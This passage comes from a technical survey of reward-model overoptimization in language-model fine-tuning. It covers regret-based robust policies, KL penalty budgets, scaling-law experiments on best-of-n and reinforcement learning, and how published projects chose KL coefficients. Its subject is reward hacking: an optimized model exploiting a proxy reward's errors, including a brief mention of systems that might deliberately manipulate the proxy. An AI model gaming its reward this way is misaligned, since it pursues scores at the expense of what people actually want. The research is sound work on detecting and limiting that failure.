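Wang and colleagues consider this too pessimistic and have the agent minimize its worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the agent's average reward and what the best policy would have earned under the same rewards. The adversary's best reply changes, too. It now adds the whole δ to one answer that scores well but that the agent rarely gives, so that the agent regrets having neglected it. The worst regret is

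δ + max over i of (r_i − δ·π_i) − E_π[r]

The policy that minimizes it follows a water-filling rule. The agent sets a level t and gives each answer except the top one a probability of (r_i − t)/δ if its reward r_i is above t, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the remaining probability. To find t, the agent starts at the level where the rewards' total excess over t equals δ, which is the quantile rule for a uniform base distribution. If the answers above t fall short of the top reward by more than δ in total, the agent raises t until they no longer do.

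The table shows both policies for a prompt with four possible answers, whose learned rewards are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.

| δ | Best worst-case regret | Best worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 75%, 25%, 0, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 58%, 33%, 8%, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0 |
| 4 | 46%, 33%, 21%, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0 |
| 20 | 29%, 27%, 24%, 19% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

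At δ = 1, the regret policy has a worst-case regret of 0.375, compared with 0.75 for the value policy and 0.5 for an agent that always gives the top answer. But its worst-case value is lower than the value policy's, 1.125 instead of 1.25.

As δ shrinks to zero, the agent always gives the top answer. For a large δ, each of n answers gets a probability of 1/n plus (its reward minus the average reward)/δ, so the policy approaches the uniform distribution. A cautious quantilizer or KL-penalized agent instead returns to π₀, which at least produces fluent text. Choosing uniformly among all possible strings of tokens would produce gibberish, so designers can't use the formula to decide what a very cautious language model should do.

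Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy whenever the proxy ranks the answers correctly and only the sizes of the rewards are wrong. But in that case, always giving the top answer is better than either policy. Robustness is useful only when the ranking is wrong, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Setting the budget

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the algorithm works with 16 sampled answers per prompt. It adds a bonus to each answer's proxy score and then trains as usual. The bonus is larger for answers with high scores and smaller for those the model already gives often. The theoretical δ would have to grow with the number of possible answers, so Wang and colleagues rescale it to the sample. Their standard fixed budget is 40, or 2.5 points of error for each of the 16 answers.

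They suggest a pilot run to find a starting value:

1. Draw a small set of prompts and sample some answers from the model before fine-tuning.
2. Score the answers with both the proxy and a stronger reward model.
3. Add up the differences for each prompt and average over prompts.

The remaining settings come from a search on held-out prompts, scored by the same stronger model. The paper describes no step that puts the two models' scores on a common scale, so part of the measured difference could be a difference in units.

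The pilot measures errors on ordinary answers, and the errors grow as the model moves away from them. Wang and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the measured divergence:

budget = base budget + α·KL(π‖π₀)

They justify this with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, treating its exponential average as a constant because it depends only on π₀. The coefficient α then takes the place of β. But choosing a good β requires knowing the spread and tails of the errors, which the pilot doesn't measure.

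They chose α = 10 from a grid that ran from 0.5 to 10. If they counted KL over whole answers, as in their plots, the budget at the best point of training would have been about 325, or 20 points of error per answer. The proxy score had risen by only 2.5 points by then, so α is hard to interpret as an estimate of the reward model's error. They also describe the budget in the reported runs as α times the recent average KL, with no base budget, so the pilot may not have affected the best result.

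### How the budget did in practice

The experiments fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters, using a reward model with 184 million parameters as the proxy. Wang and colleagues had trained the proxy further on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by a separate reward model, which also supplied the gold reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds. For each method, the table shows the highest gold reward reached, as a gain over the starting model, with the proxy score and the KL divergence at that point. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods with no correction for reward error.

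| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy score at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, budget grows with KL | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 nats |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 nats |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 nats |
| Regret, bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 nats |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 nats |

Two ways of combining several reward models reached 0.94 and 1.00, and the behavior-supported method of Dai and colleagues reached 0.96. Optimizing the worst-case value did worse than no correction, which supports using regret instead. Giving the whole bonus to a single sampled answer did slightly worse than plain PPO, so the gain depends on how the algorithm spreads the bonus and sets the budget.

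With a weaker proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, the methods differed more and overoptimization was worse. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2%, all the methods did about equally well.

The paper reports little about sensitivity to δ, which is what a designer most needs to know. Wang and colleagues tried three fixed budgets (10, 20 and 40) and 20 combinations of α and a smoothing parameter. They report that a budget tied to KL was more stable than a fixed one, but they don't give the gold reward at each setting. The α they selected was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. The paper describes no similar search for PPO or GRPO, and the gold model that guided the search also produced the final scores. Both could explain part of the 0.16 advantage over GRPO.

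Locating any of the peaks also requires the gold reward. The proxy score kept rising after the gold reward had peaked, a pattern Gao and colleagues made well known, so a designer who saw only the proxy would not have known when to stop.

### Does KL only limit the damage?

Wang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of every run, as some recent training efforts do. In their view, an agent that maximizes a faulty proxy still has the wrong objective, even if it stays within a small distance of π₀. They call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage the proxy can do but doesn't repair it. They prefer to optimize a corrected reward.

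A defender of the KL penalty could reply that the distinction is weaker than it looks. Subtracting β·ln(π/π₀) from each answer's score also corrects the reward, and Brekelmans and colleagues showed that the subtracted term equals the worst error in the KL penalty's ambiguity set. The regret bonus doesn't repair the proxy, because it uses only the proxy's scores and the model's probabilities and adds no information about what people want. Its best version even depends on measured KL, through an inequality that also justifies the KL penalty.

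The experiments can't settle the dispute, because they include no agent with a KL penalty. The best run peaked 32 nats from the starting model, and a penalty might have held GRPO near its own peak, where it trailed the best run by only 0.16. But one result favors Wang and colleagues. At nearly the same KL, the regret method earned a true reward of 1.43 and the worst-case-value method 0.79, so distance from π₀ does not determine true reward, and a cap on KL would treat the two policies alike.

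### When the raters are wrong

Every radius in this section measures how far the learned rewards could be from the ones that produced the comparisons. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the gold model produced the comparisons, so the choices followed the true objective. Human raters are less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hosking and co-authors, who found that people's scores over-reward assertive answers. Suppose that an assertive tone adds 0.5 to the log-odds that people will prefer an answer, although it makes the answer no better. With 10,000 comparisons of assertive answers, the unresolved gap is 0.05, a tenth of the bias, and more comparisons would shrink the gap further without reducing the bias. No likelihood-ratio test can detect the bias, because the biased rewards fit the data best.

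A single reward per answer also hides differences between raters. Suppose that two-thirds of the raters prefer answer A 80% of the time and the other third prefer answer B 80% of the time. Together they choose A 60% of the time, so the reward model learns a difference of 0.41 in favor of A. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of that difference is 0.02. But the true difference for the minority is 1.39 in favor of B, so the learned difference is wrong by 1.8 for them. The pooled choices look the same as they would if every rater chose A 60% of the time.

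If designers know which group each rater belongs to, they can build an ambiguity set from the groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, fit the Bradley–Terry rule to each group separately and train the model to minimize the misfit for the worst-off group by shifting weight during training toward the groups with the largest losses. The adversary can only reweight the recorded groups, so the designers don't have to choose a radius. On survey data about opinions around the world, the method improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the differences between groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance, and they offer a version that compromises between the two goals. The set doesn't protect against a bias that all the groups share, such as a taste for assertive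 answers, because every mixture of the groups has it.

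## Measuring where proxy reward stops helping

The calibrations so far estimate the proxy's error and then work out how far the agent can safely move. Designers who have a second, better scorer can measure that distance directly by optimizing the proxy harder and harder and noting where the better scorer's scores start to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI.

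### The design

People's judgments would have cost too much, so a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters. It came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human feedback. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with a language model and always marked the one with the higher gold score as the better one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for testing. On the other 90,000 they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two smaller proxies did little better than chance, so they left them out.)

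They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. They shifted the scores so that the model's answers averaged 0 before optimization, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

### Best-of-n and the quantilizer

An answer with base probability p appears among n draws with probability at most n·p, so best-of-n raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of n. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap. If the proxy overrates answers drawn from the base distribution by at most k on average, it overrates the answers either method selects by at most n·k on average.

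The quantilizer raises every answer in the top 1/n by the full factor n. Best-of-n raises an answer at percentile u of the proxy's ranking, counted from 0 to 1, by n·u^(n−1), which reaches n only at the very top. The logarithm of u averages −1/n over the answers that best-of-n picks, so its KL divergence equals the limit that Mroueh gives:

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − 1 + 1/n

Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the base policy, compared with 2.8 for the quantilizer with the same cap. Its average proxy score in the running example is also lower, at 1.77 compared with 1.97, although both can lose 16k. The rule for q therefore doesn't give the best n exactly. With k = 0.05, the best n is about 10, which guarantees 1.04, while the 10% quantilizer guarantees 1.25.

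### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL and fitted one curve to the gold reward R for each method. (They write α and β for a and b.)

Best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues think a is lower than the proxy's own slope mostly because the proxy is noisy. Independent Gaussian noise would only slow the rise, so they attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

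"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats. The curve then predicted results well when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the paper tested extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

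At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n this means a − 2b·d = 0, and for reinforcement learning a − b·ln d − b = 0. The peaks are at

Best-of-n: d = a/(2b), so KL = a²/(4b²)

Reinforcement learning: d = exp(a/b − 1), so KL = exp(2a/b − 2)

The gold reward at the peak is a²/(4b) for best-of-n and b·exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

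The KL budget depends only on the ratio a/b. Gao and colleagues plotted their fitted coefficients without listing the values, so the table shows the budget for a range of ratios. The two methods have separate fits, so the same proxy can have a different ratio for each.

| a/b | Best-of-n: KL at the peak | Best-of-n: n at the peak | Reinforcement learning: KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 nats | 4 | 2.7 nats |
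| 2 | 1.0 nats | 6 | 7.4 nats |
| 2.5 | 1.6 nats | 12 | 20 nats |
| 3 | 2.3 nats | 25 | 55 nats |

The reinforcement-learning budget is very sensitive to the fitted values of a and b. Raising a/b by 7%, from 2.65 to 2.83, moves the peak from 27 to 39 nats. Designers who estimate a and b early in a training run and extrapolate to the peak can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A mistake of that size loses fairly little of the gain, because both curves are flat near the top. Stopping at half the peak's KL loses 9% of the largest gain for best-of-n and 5% for reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak's KL loses 17% and 8%. But by these formulas, the gain over the starting model falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

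### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b with both methods, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size. With a fixed, the budget grows very quickly as b falls. For example, when a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but a and b did not follow a clean formula as the amount of data changed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. Gao and colleagues suspected, and found weak evidence, that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever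 their size and data. Such a link would be useful because designers can measure held-out error without a gold model.

The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Some changes to a language model add divergence without affecting either reward, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. A peak at 2 nats for best-of-n therefore doesn't justify a cap of 2 nats in fine-tuning. The two methods' results looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

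Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during fine-tuning. Suppose this happens in m rounds (k in the paper), each covering an equal share of the distance. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, the gold reward rises by b·d·ln m. The peak is then m times as far out, which multiplies the KL budget by m², so two rounds would allow four times the KL. They expect this estimate to fail when there are many short rounds, and they didn't test it.

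### The KL penalty worked like stopping early

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. They tested the penalty separately with a proxy and a language model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. So the penalty had the same effect as stopping an unpenalized run early.

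The penalized runs had a higher proxy score at the same KL, as the theory predicts, since the tilted policy gains the most proxy score per nat of KL. In this experiment, the extra proxy score brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

This evidence suggests that designers can use a measured peak as a cap on KL, and that β matters only because it affects how far the model moves from its starting point. But Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement-learning method, PPO, also penalizes moving away from a recent version of the model. That penalty slows the drift from the starting model too, and they didn't know why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

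### Fine-tuning without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to overoptimize, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries of 256 posts beat reference summaries from the dataset.

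The win rate rose with KL and then fell. The formula d·(a − b·ln d) fitted this curve well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The two formulas can put the peak in different places, so a good fit over the measured range isn't enough to locate the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues also show why β alone can't determine the KL budget. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the starting point than DPO. Runs with loose KL budgets often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so designers who evaluate only the finished model can miss the peak.

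DPO implies a reward for each answer, and designers can check how often that reward predicts the human choice. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no clear relation to the win rate, so it did not offer a substitute for the judge. This is evidence against using error on comparisons to locate the peak, at least for methods of this kind.

### Finding the best n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the peak of best-of-n without fitting a curve to it. They call the n beyond which the true reward falls the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of the starting model's answers:

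1. Score each answer with the proxy and with a trusted judge, such as a stronger reward model.
2. Replace each proxy score by its percentile u in the sample.
3. For any n, predict the average true reward of best-of-n by giving each answer the weight n·u^(n−1).
4. Choose the n at which the prediction stops rising.

In the toy example, the true reward of an answer at proxy-reward percentile u is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), so the best answers are at about the 92nd percentile. The average true reward of best-of-n is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.6 nats. On a scale where the best single answer scores 1, the average is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at the peak and 0.27 at n = 100.

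The average true reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, even if the true reward is bounded. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average turns at most once, which would make the search easy, but their proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For example, suppose an answer at percentile u has a true reward of u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which always lies between 0 and 1. The average under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100). It peaks at 0.55 when n is 4, falls to 0.45 around n = 26, and then climbs to 0.92 by n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if the true reward itself rises and then falls as the percentile increases. Otherwise, designers should check the whole range of n that they might use.

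In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was worse when a quarter of the labels were wrong and more visible when the proxy had less data. In some runs any optimization lowered the gold reward, so the best n was 1. In others the gold reward fell or stayed flat, then rose at large n.

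A softer rule picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. With a well-chosen temperature, its gold reward reached about the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat as n grew. Choosing the temperature still requires the trusted judge.

Recent work finds the same pattern elsewhere. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows. Scoring the answers more pessimistically removes the fall. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, best-of-n selects overrated actions more often as n grows. At n = 75, choosing softly among the actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one helped modestly, but no single temperature was best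 both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al.) puts the limit on the rewards themselves. It uses several reward models, each covering one aspect of quality, and limits each to the score beyond which further increases stop helping. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that different optimization methods look more alike when measured by proxy score than by KL. But finding each limit requires a trusted judge, and an agent can reach the same score with good answers or bad ones.

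### How the budget grows with data

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, which is 8 nats of KL divergence.

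Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The designers have M comparisons, and each possible answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Then no policy can gain more than

σ·√(2·min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The KL term is the bound for normal distributions from the section on tails. The other term reflects how much the designers can learn from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The designers know nothing about any other answer, so they can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Increasing the divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats can't raise the limit.

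If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), this budget is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. If one answer in a thousand is relevant, the budgets are 0.8 and 6.4 nats. When pM is large, ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats whatever p is. p represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which nobody can measure directly. Aouad and colleagues prove that some dataset and proxy achieve gains of this kind, but only up to about ln(p·√(2M)) nats. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 that is 6.7 nats, so the two limits differ by a factor of two even when p is known.

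The experiments support the predicted effect of data on the peak's height. The largest gold reward rose linearly with √(ln M), and for the smallest proxy this fit explained 99.2% of the variation. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy don't distinguish between the two fits. The linear fit in √(ln M) also held when noise changed a third of the labels, and when exponential tilting, the ideal form of a KL penalty, replaced best-of-n.

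The fits describe the height of the peak, but designers need the KL at which it occurs to set a budget. Aouad and colleagues also added data by increasing the number of prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, and the result may not hold for designers who collect more comparisons on the same prompts.

The theory also explains a plateau in true reward better than a fall. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at the average true reward implied by the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy never lowers the expected true reward, because the expected proxy score and the expected true reward are equal. A fall therefore requires a proxy that estimates these averages incorrectly, as real proxies do. The number of comparisons doesn't indicate how large the errors are.

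### What the average hides

A peak is the distance at which one gold scorer's ratings, averaged over a set of prompts, begin to fall. The ratings for individual prompts can begin to fall at very different distances. Suppose half the prompts follow a best-of-n curve that peaks at 1 nat and the other half follow one that peaks at 9 nats, with the same b. The average peaks at 4 nats. At that distance the second group gets 89% of its largest possible gain, but the first group has lost all of its gain. A designer who looked only at the average would miss that loss.

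Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" using a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the answer was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was an answer about a tornado, which scores −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, which scores 0.55. For this prompt, the gold reward rises, falls and rises again as n increases.

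The gold scorer also makes mistakes, and a policy can exploit them without lowering the measured gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. Gold models and proxies trained on similar data may share some mistakes, in which case the measured peak would come later than the true one. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating their formulas to systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their GPT-3 models could not.

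An evaluation can miss rare disasters even if its gold scorer is perfect. Suppose that one ordinary answer in 100,000 is a disaster that lowers true reward by 1,000 standard deviations, and that the proxy ranks it first. Best-of-16 would give such an answer about once in 6,250 prompts, for an average loss of 0.16 standard deviations. An evaluation with 256 prompts, as many as Rafailov and colleagues used, would miss it 96% of the time. The quantile bound does include this loss, since k is 0.01 here and 16k is 0.16, but the designers have to know k.

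## How KL coefficients are set in language-model fine-tuning

Designers have to choose a KL coefficient before they know where the true objective peaks, and most have no gold reward model to measure it with. Papers and model reports since 2019 have used coefficients from 0 to 0.35. In the recipes below, researchers picked a KL divergence that seemed reasonable, compared several coefficients by answer quality, reused a number from an earlier paper, or dropped the penalty. None of them derived the coefficient from an estimate of the reward model's error.

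### Aiming for a target KL

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for later work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They rescaled the reward model so that the base model's answers had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1, the same scale as the running example. They then subtracted β times the log ratio for the whole answer from each answer's reward.

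Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target KL and let β vary during training:

error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

When the KL divergence from the base model exceeds the target, β rises and pulls the model back. When the divergence is below the target, β falls. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for happy text, over continuations of 24 tokens. If the scores follow a bell curve, these targets correspond to β values of 0.29 and 0.22. People preferred the results to the base model's text 86% of the time for descriptive text and 88% for happy text. For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues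 kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model exploring, and it keeps answers within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task, because raters judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model wrote strings of repeated words. Here the penalty covers something the designers knew the proxy left out, so even a perfect model of style would have needed it.

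A KL penalty can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. In work by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers noticed only after training had finished.

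Later researchers also aimed for a distance, though less formally. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used a coefficient of 0.02 for most runs and describes choosing it "in an ad-hoc way to target a KL range we deemed reasonable". *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) needed policies at matching distances to compare different rewards fairly. It used a heuristic to predict the distance at which training would settle for a given coefficient, which led to values such as 0.169 and 0.182.

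The adaptive rule is still available in PyTorch, whose *AdaptiveKLController* takes a target KL, a starting coefficient and a setting for how quickly to adjust the coefficient. But in *Lecture 10*, from the course accompanying the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that practitioners have moved back to a small fixed β or to none. TRL is another popular library, and its developers removed its controller when they rewrote the library.

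### Comparing coefficients by the answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarizers with a range of KL coefficients to find out how far they could optimize a reward model before its scores became useless. They asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. The sweep included a model with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. The two main runs used a coefficient of β = 0.05 and ended 18 and 14 nats from their starting points.

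OpenAI's InstructGPT project ran a similar sweep for a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that human ratings were poor at KL coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. This held even though the team also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning, which restrains the model too.

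The best coefficient depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller one, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With the larger one, a smaller β gave better results. The theory in the earlier sections would predict this if the larger model has smaller errors, but the coefficients were chosen by trial and error.

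The best coefficient also depends on which judge scores the answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, the score was highest at the lowest β in the sweep. The paper's explanation is that the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing them harder also produced answers that GPT-4 rated highly. Designers who relied on that benchmark would have concluded that they needed almost no KL penalty.

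Other papers reuse a number. *REBEL* (2024) trained models on Reddit summaries with 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues had used for the same task. It used 0.05 for four reinforcement-learning methods and as the β of DPO. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) used 0.2. By 2026 some large runs had no KL penalty. Lambert's examples are *GLM-5* (2026), an openly released Chinese model; Moonshot AI's Kimi K3; and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal.

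The table collects the published values. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Source | KL coefficient | Charged on | Reward scale | KL reached | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, style | Adjusted during training | Whole answer | Mean 0, variance 1 | 6 and 10 nats | Makes runs comparable |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 | Whole answer | Mean 0, variance 1 | – | – |
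| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | Whole answer | Human-written summaries average 0 | 18 and 14 nats | Sweep with human raters |
| 2021 | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Mostly 0.02 | – | Human-written summaries average 0 | – | KL range that seemed reasonable |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Best at 0.01 to 0.02 | Each token | – | – | Sweep with human raters |
| 2024 | *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* | 0.057 to 0.32 | – | Raw or transformed scores | Matched across rewards | Predicted final KL |
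| 2024 | *REBEL* | 0.05 | Whole answer | – | – | Same for all methods |
| 2025 | *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* | 0.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2026 | *GLM-5* | 0 | – | – | – | Faster improvement |
| 2026 | TMax | 0 | – | – | – | Higher reward than with a penalty |

A KL coefficient applied to each token is comparable to one applied to the whole answer, unless the program averages over the tokens. *Safe RLHF* (2023), for example, subtracts a penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. If later tokens count as much as earlier ones, the per-token penalties add up to one penalty on the whole answer.

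In *Safe RLHF* the reference model also changes, because training runs in rounds and each round measures KL from the model the previous round produced. If scores follow a bell curve and two rounds each move the model 5 nats in the same direction, the final model is 20 nats from the original, because KL grows with the square of the distance.

### Why β means nothing without the reward scale

Only the ratio U/β affects the best policy under a KL penalty, so doubling the rewards while keeping β fixed has the same effect as halving β. Setting the variance of the scores to 1 fixes their scale, but setting the average score of the human-written summaries to 0 only adds a constant to every score, which doesn't change the best policy.

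For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the divergence is

KL = s²/(2β²)

With s = 1, this equals 1/(2β²), as in the running example. A coefficient of 0.2 gives 12.5 nats, 0.1 gives 50, and 0.03 gives about 560. The last would put the average score 33 standard deviations above the base model's, far outside the range where a bell curve could describe a language model's answers.

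Stiennon and colleagues published the KL coefficient and final KL for six runs, so we can solve the formula for s and see whether it holds.

| Reward model | β | KL reached | Implied spread s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.35 | 1.8 nats | 0.66 |
| Third version, 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 nats | 0.28 |
| Third version, 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 nats | 0.30 |
| Third version, 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19.0 nats | 0.31 |
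| Final version, 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18.0 nats | 0.30 |
| Final version, 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14.0 nats | 0.26 |

For the third reward model, a single value of s, about 0.3, roughly accounts for all three runs. This is an effective spread that also reflects any shortfall in training, so the real standard deviation of the scores could be different. For the early reward model, s has to be twice as large, so the same β would have moved a summarizer about four to five times as many nats away. At s = 0.3, InstructGPT's best coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01 would correspond to about 110 and 450 nats. Because the same coefficient can produce very different KLs in different projects, the KL should be checked whenever a coefficient is reused.

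One short trial run may be enough to make that check. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training at Anthropic. They attribute this to a small policy change altering the reward in proportion to its size and the KL in proportion to its square. In the bell-curve case, the slope of that line is s√2. A designer who measures a slope of 0.42 can infer s = 0.3 and set β to 0.067 for a target of 10 nats. The slope measures the proxy's scale but not its errors, so the designer still needs another basis for choosing the target.

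Transforming the reward also changes its scale. *Transforming and Combining Rewards* passed scores through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens out for high scores, so raising a raw score from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03 to the transformed reward. Once the model's answers score well, increasing the KL further gains little reward. The transformed reward therefore needed a smaller coefficient than the raw one to reach the same KL distance.

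GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a fraction p of the answers are correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 on an easy prompt where half the answers are correct, and about 0.1 on a hard prompt where 1% are. If designers subtract the KL penalty before the division, the division also multiplies the penalty by 2 on the easy prompt and by about 10 on the hard one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives this factor and notes that it varies across prompts and over training. If designers subtract the penalty after the division, only the reward is rescaled. The penalty per nat, measured in raw reward, is then about a fifth as large on the hard prompt as on the easy one. The same KL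 coefficient can therefore restrain the model by different amounts on different prompts.

### The β of direct preference optimization

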